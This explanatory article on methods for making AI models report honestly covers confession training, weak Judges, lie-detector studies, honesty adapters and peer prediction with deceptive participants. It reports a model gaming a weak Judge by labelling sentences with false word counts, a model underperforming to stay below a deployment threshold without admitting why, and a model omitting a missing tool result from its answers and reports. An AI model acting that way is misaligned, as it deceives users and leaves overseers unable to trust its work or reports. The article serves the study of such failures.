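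One test of this used a deliberately weak Judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the Judge became worse at noticing violations. The same Judge also scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100% during training. This strongly supports the argument in a case where the violation is easy to state and check.

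On tests unlike the training tasks, confession training made models more likely to say that misbehaviour had caused them to fail an objective. It seemed to have the opposite effect on a test where a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. The model often admitted giving wrong answers, but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Models were also less likely to confess when they were confused than when they had knowingly broken a rule. Confessions therefore reveal cheating better than honest mistakes, and they may miss problems that the confession form doesn't ask about.

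In early comparisons, a monitor that read a model's confessions often did worse than one that read its reasoning. Some of those tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which a confession of wrongdoing may not cover. But confessions also work for models that don't write out their reasoning.

An admission can also be false. *Did you lie?*, a 2026 study of lie detectors, asked models about habits that nobody had trained them to have. Llama-3.3-70B claimed each of four such habits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in 17.5–20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in 0–2.5%. Some of the admissions may have been accurate, since models sometimes invent citations without being trained to. But a Judge that believed every admission would also reward false ones.

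A form for admitting problems achieves much less if honest answers aren't rewarded. Rocchia (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs of an agent's work in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*. In each log, a tool had accepted a query but never returned the result, and the user then asked a question that needed that result. When Rocchia asked directly whether any data was missing, the model said yes every time.

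Rocchia then asked the model to answer the user and add a structured record with a section for anything unresolved. The model mentioned the missing result in the record for 29 of the 100 logs and wrote that nothing was unresolved for the other 71. In a repeat, the counts were 30 and 70, and whenever the model left the missing result out of its answer, it also left it out of the record. Adding "Be honest in your response" to the request, without the record, reduced the share of answers that didn't mention the missing result from 73% to 9%. Most answers given with this instruction still relied on the incomplete data, but included a caveat.

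The model had therefore noticed what it failed to report. Rocchia used the model without confession training, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI removed the Judge from its method. If the model scored its own confessions, it could give full marks to a denial as easily as to an admission. A copy acting as Judge might still verify a cheat that the model points out, but it would probably accept a denial of any mistake that both miss. Nobody appears to have tested either arrangement.

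*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains the honest reporter by changing only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which is switched off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter therefore cannot change how the main model behaves, whereas confession training changes the weights that also produce the answers. Training the adapter still requires some outside evidence of which reports are honest.

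### Peer prediction among language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* does without a Judge that decides what is true. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely a second model's answer is, both before and after reading the first model's answer. The first model earns

ln(probability after reading ÷ probability before)

added up over all the other models and experts. If reading the answer raises the probability from 10% to 30%, the model earns about 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the model loses about 0.69. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps the expert predict what others will write.

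The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then had four copies of a Llama model answer questions, one of which was told to deceive, and used scores from a small expert model to build 120,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Training on these pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the models it scored, yet its scores worked better than verdicts from a seven-billion-parameter judge model. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the result. The same training barely changed the accuracy of an ordinary Llama model, so the method has so far mainly restored lost accuracy rather than taught models anything new.

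Small experts often work better than large ones. According to the researchers, a weak expert has to rely on the answer it reads because it cannot solve the problem, so a misleading answer makes its prediction much worse. Misleading answers have less effect on a strong expert, which can often predict the other answers without help. The table shows how closely scores matched correctness for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

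| Parameters of the expert or Judge | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, so how they compare matters more than their exact values. With the largest expert, correct answers scored slightly worse than wrong ones, and asking a large Judge directly gave the best result in the table. Peer prediction is therefore most promising when no Judge of similar ability is available. Its results also depend on the subject. When the researchers averaged results within each subject area, the correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities, and negative for general knowledge.

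The researchers also tested a copy of the model as the expert. For each of six models, they compared an honest version with one instructed to deceive, and used the same model to score both. Depending on the model, the honest version scored higher on 53% to 74% of questions, where chance would give 50%. For three models, the figure was only 53% or 54%. Using a different model as the expert gave better results on average, reaching 81% in the best case, but in one pairing the expert favoured the deceptive version.

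The number of deceptive participants also mattered. In groups of four Llama models with a seven-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when only one model deceived, but lower when two or more did. When the expert was much smaller, honest answers still mostly scored higher with two deceivers, but results were mixed with three.

These groups had passed the kind of tipping point described in the last section. Copies of one model could reach such a point together during training. Honest copies could also mislead the expert, because a mistake they all make helps the expert predict the next answer just as much as the truth would.
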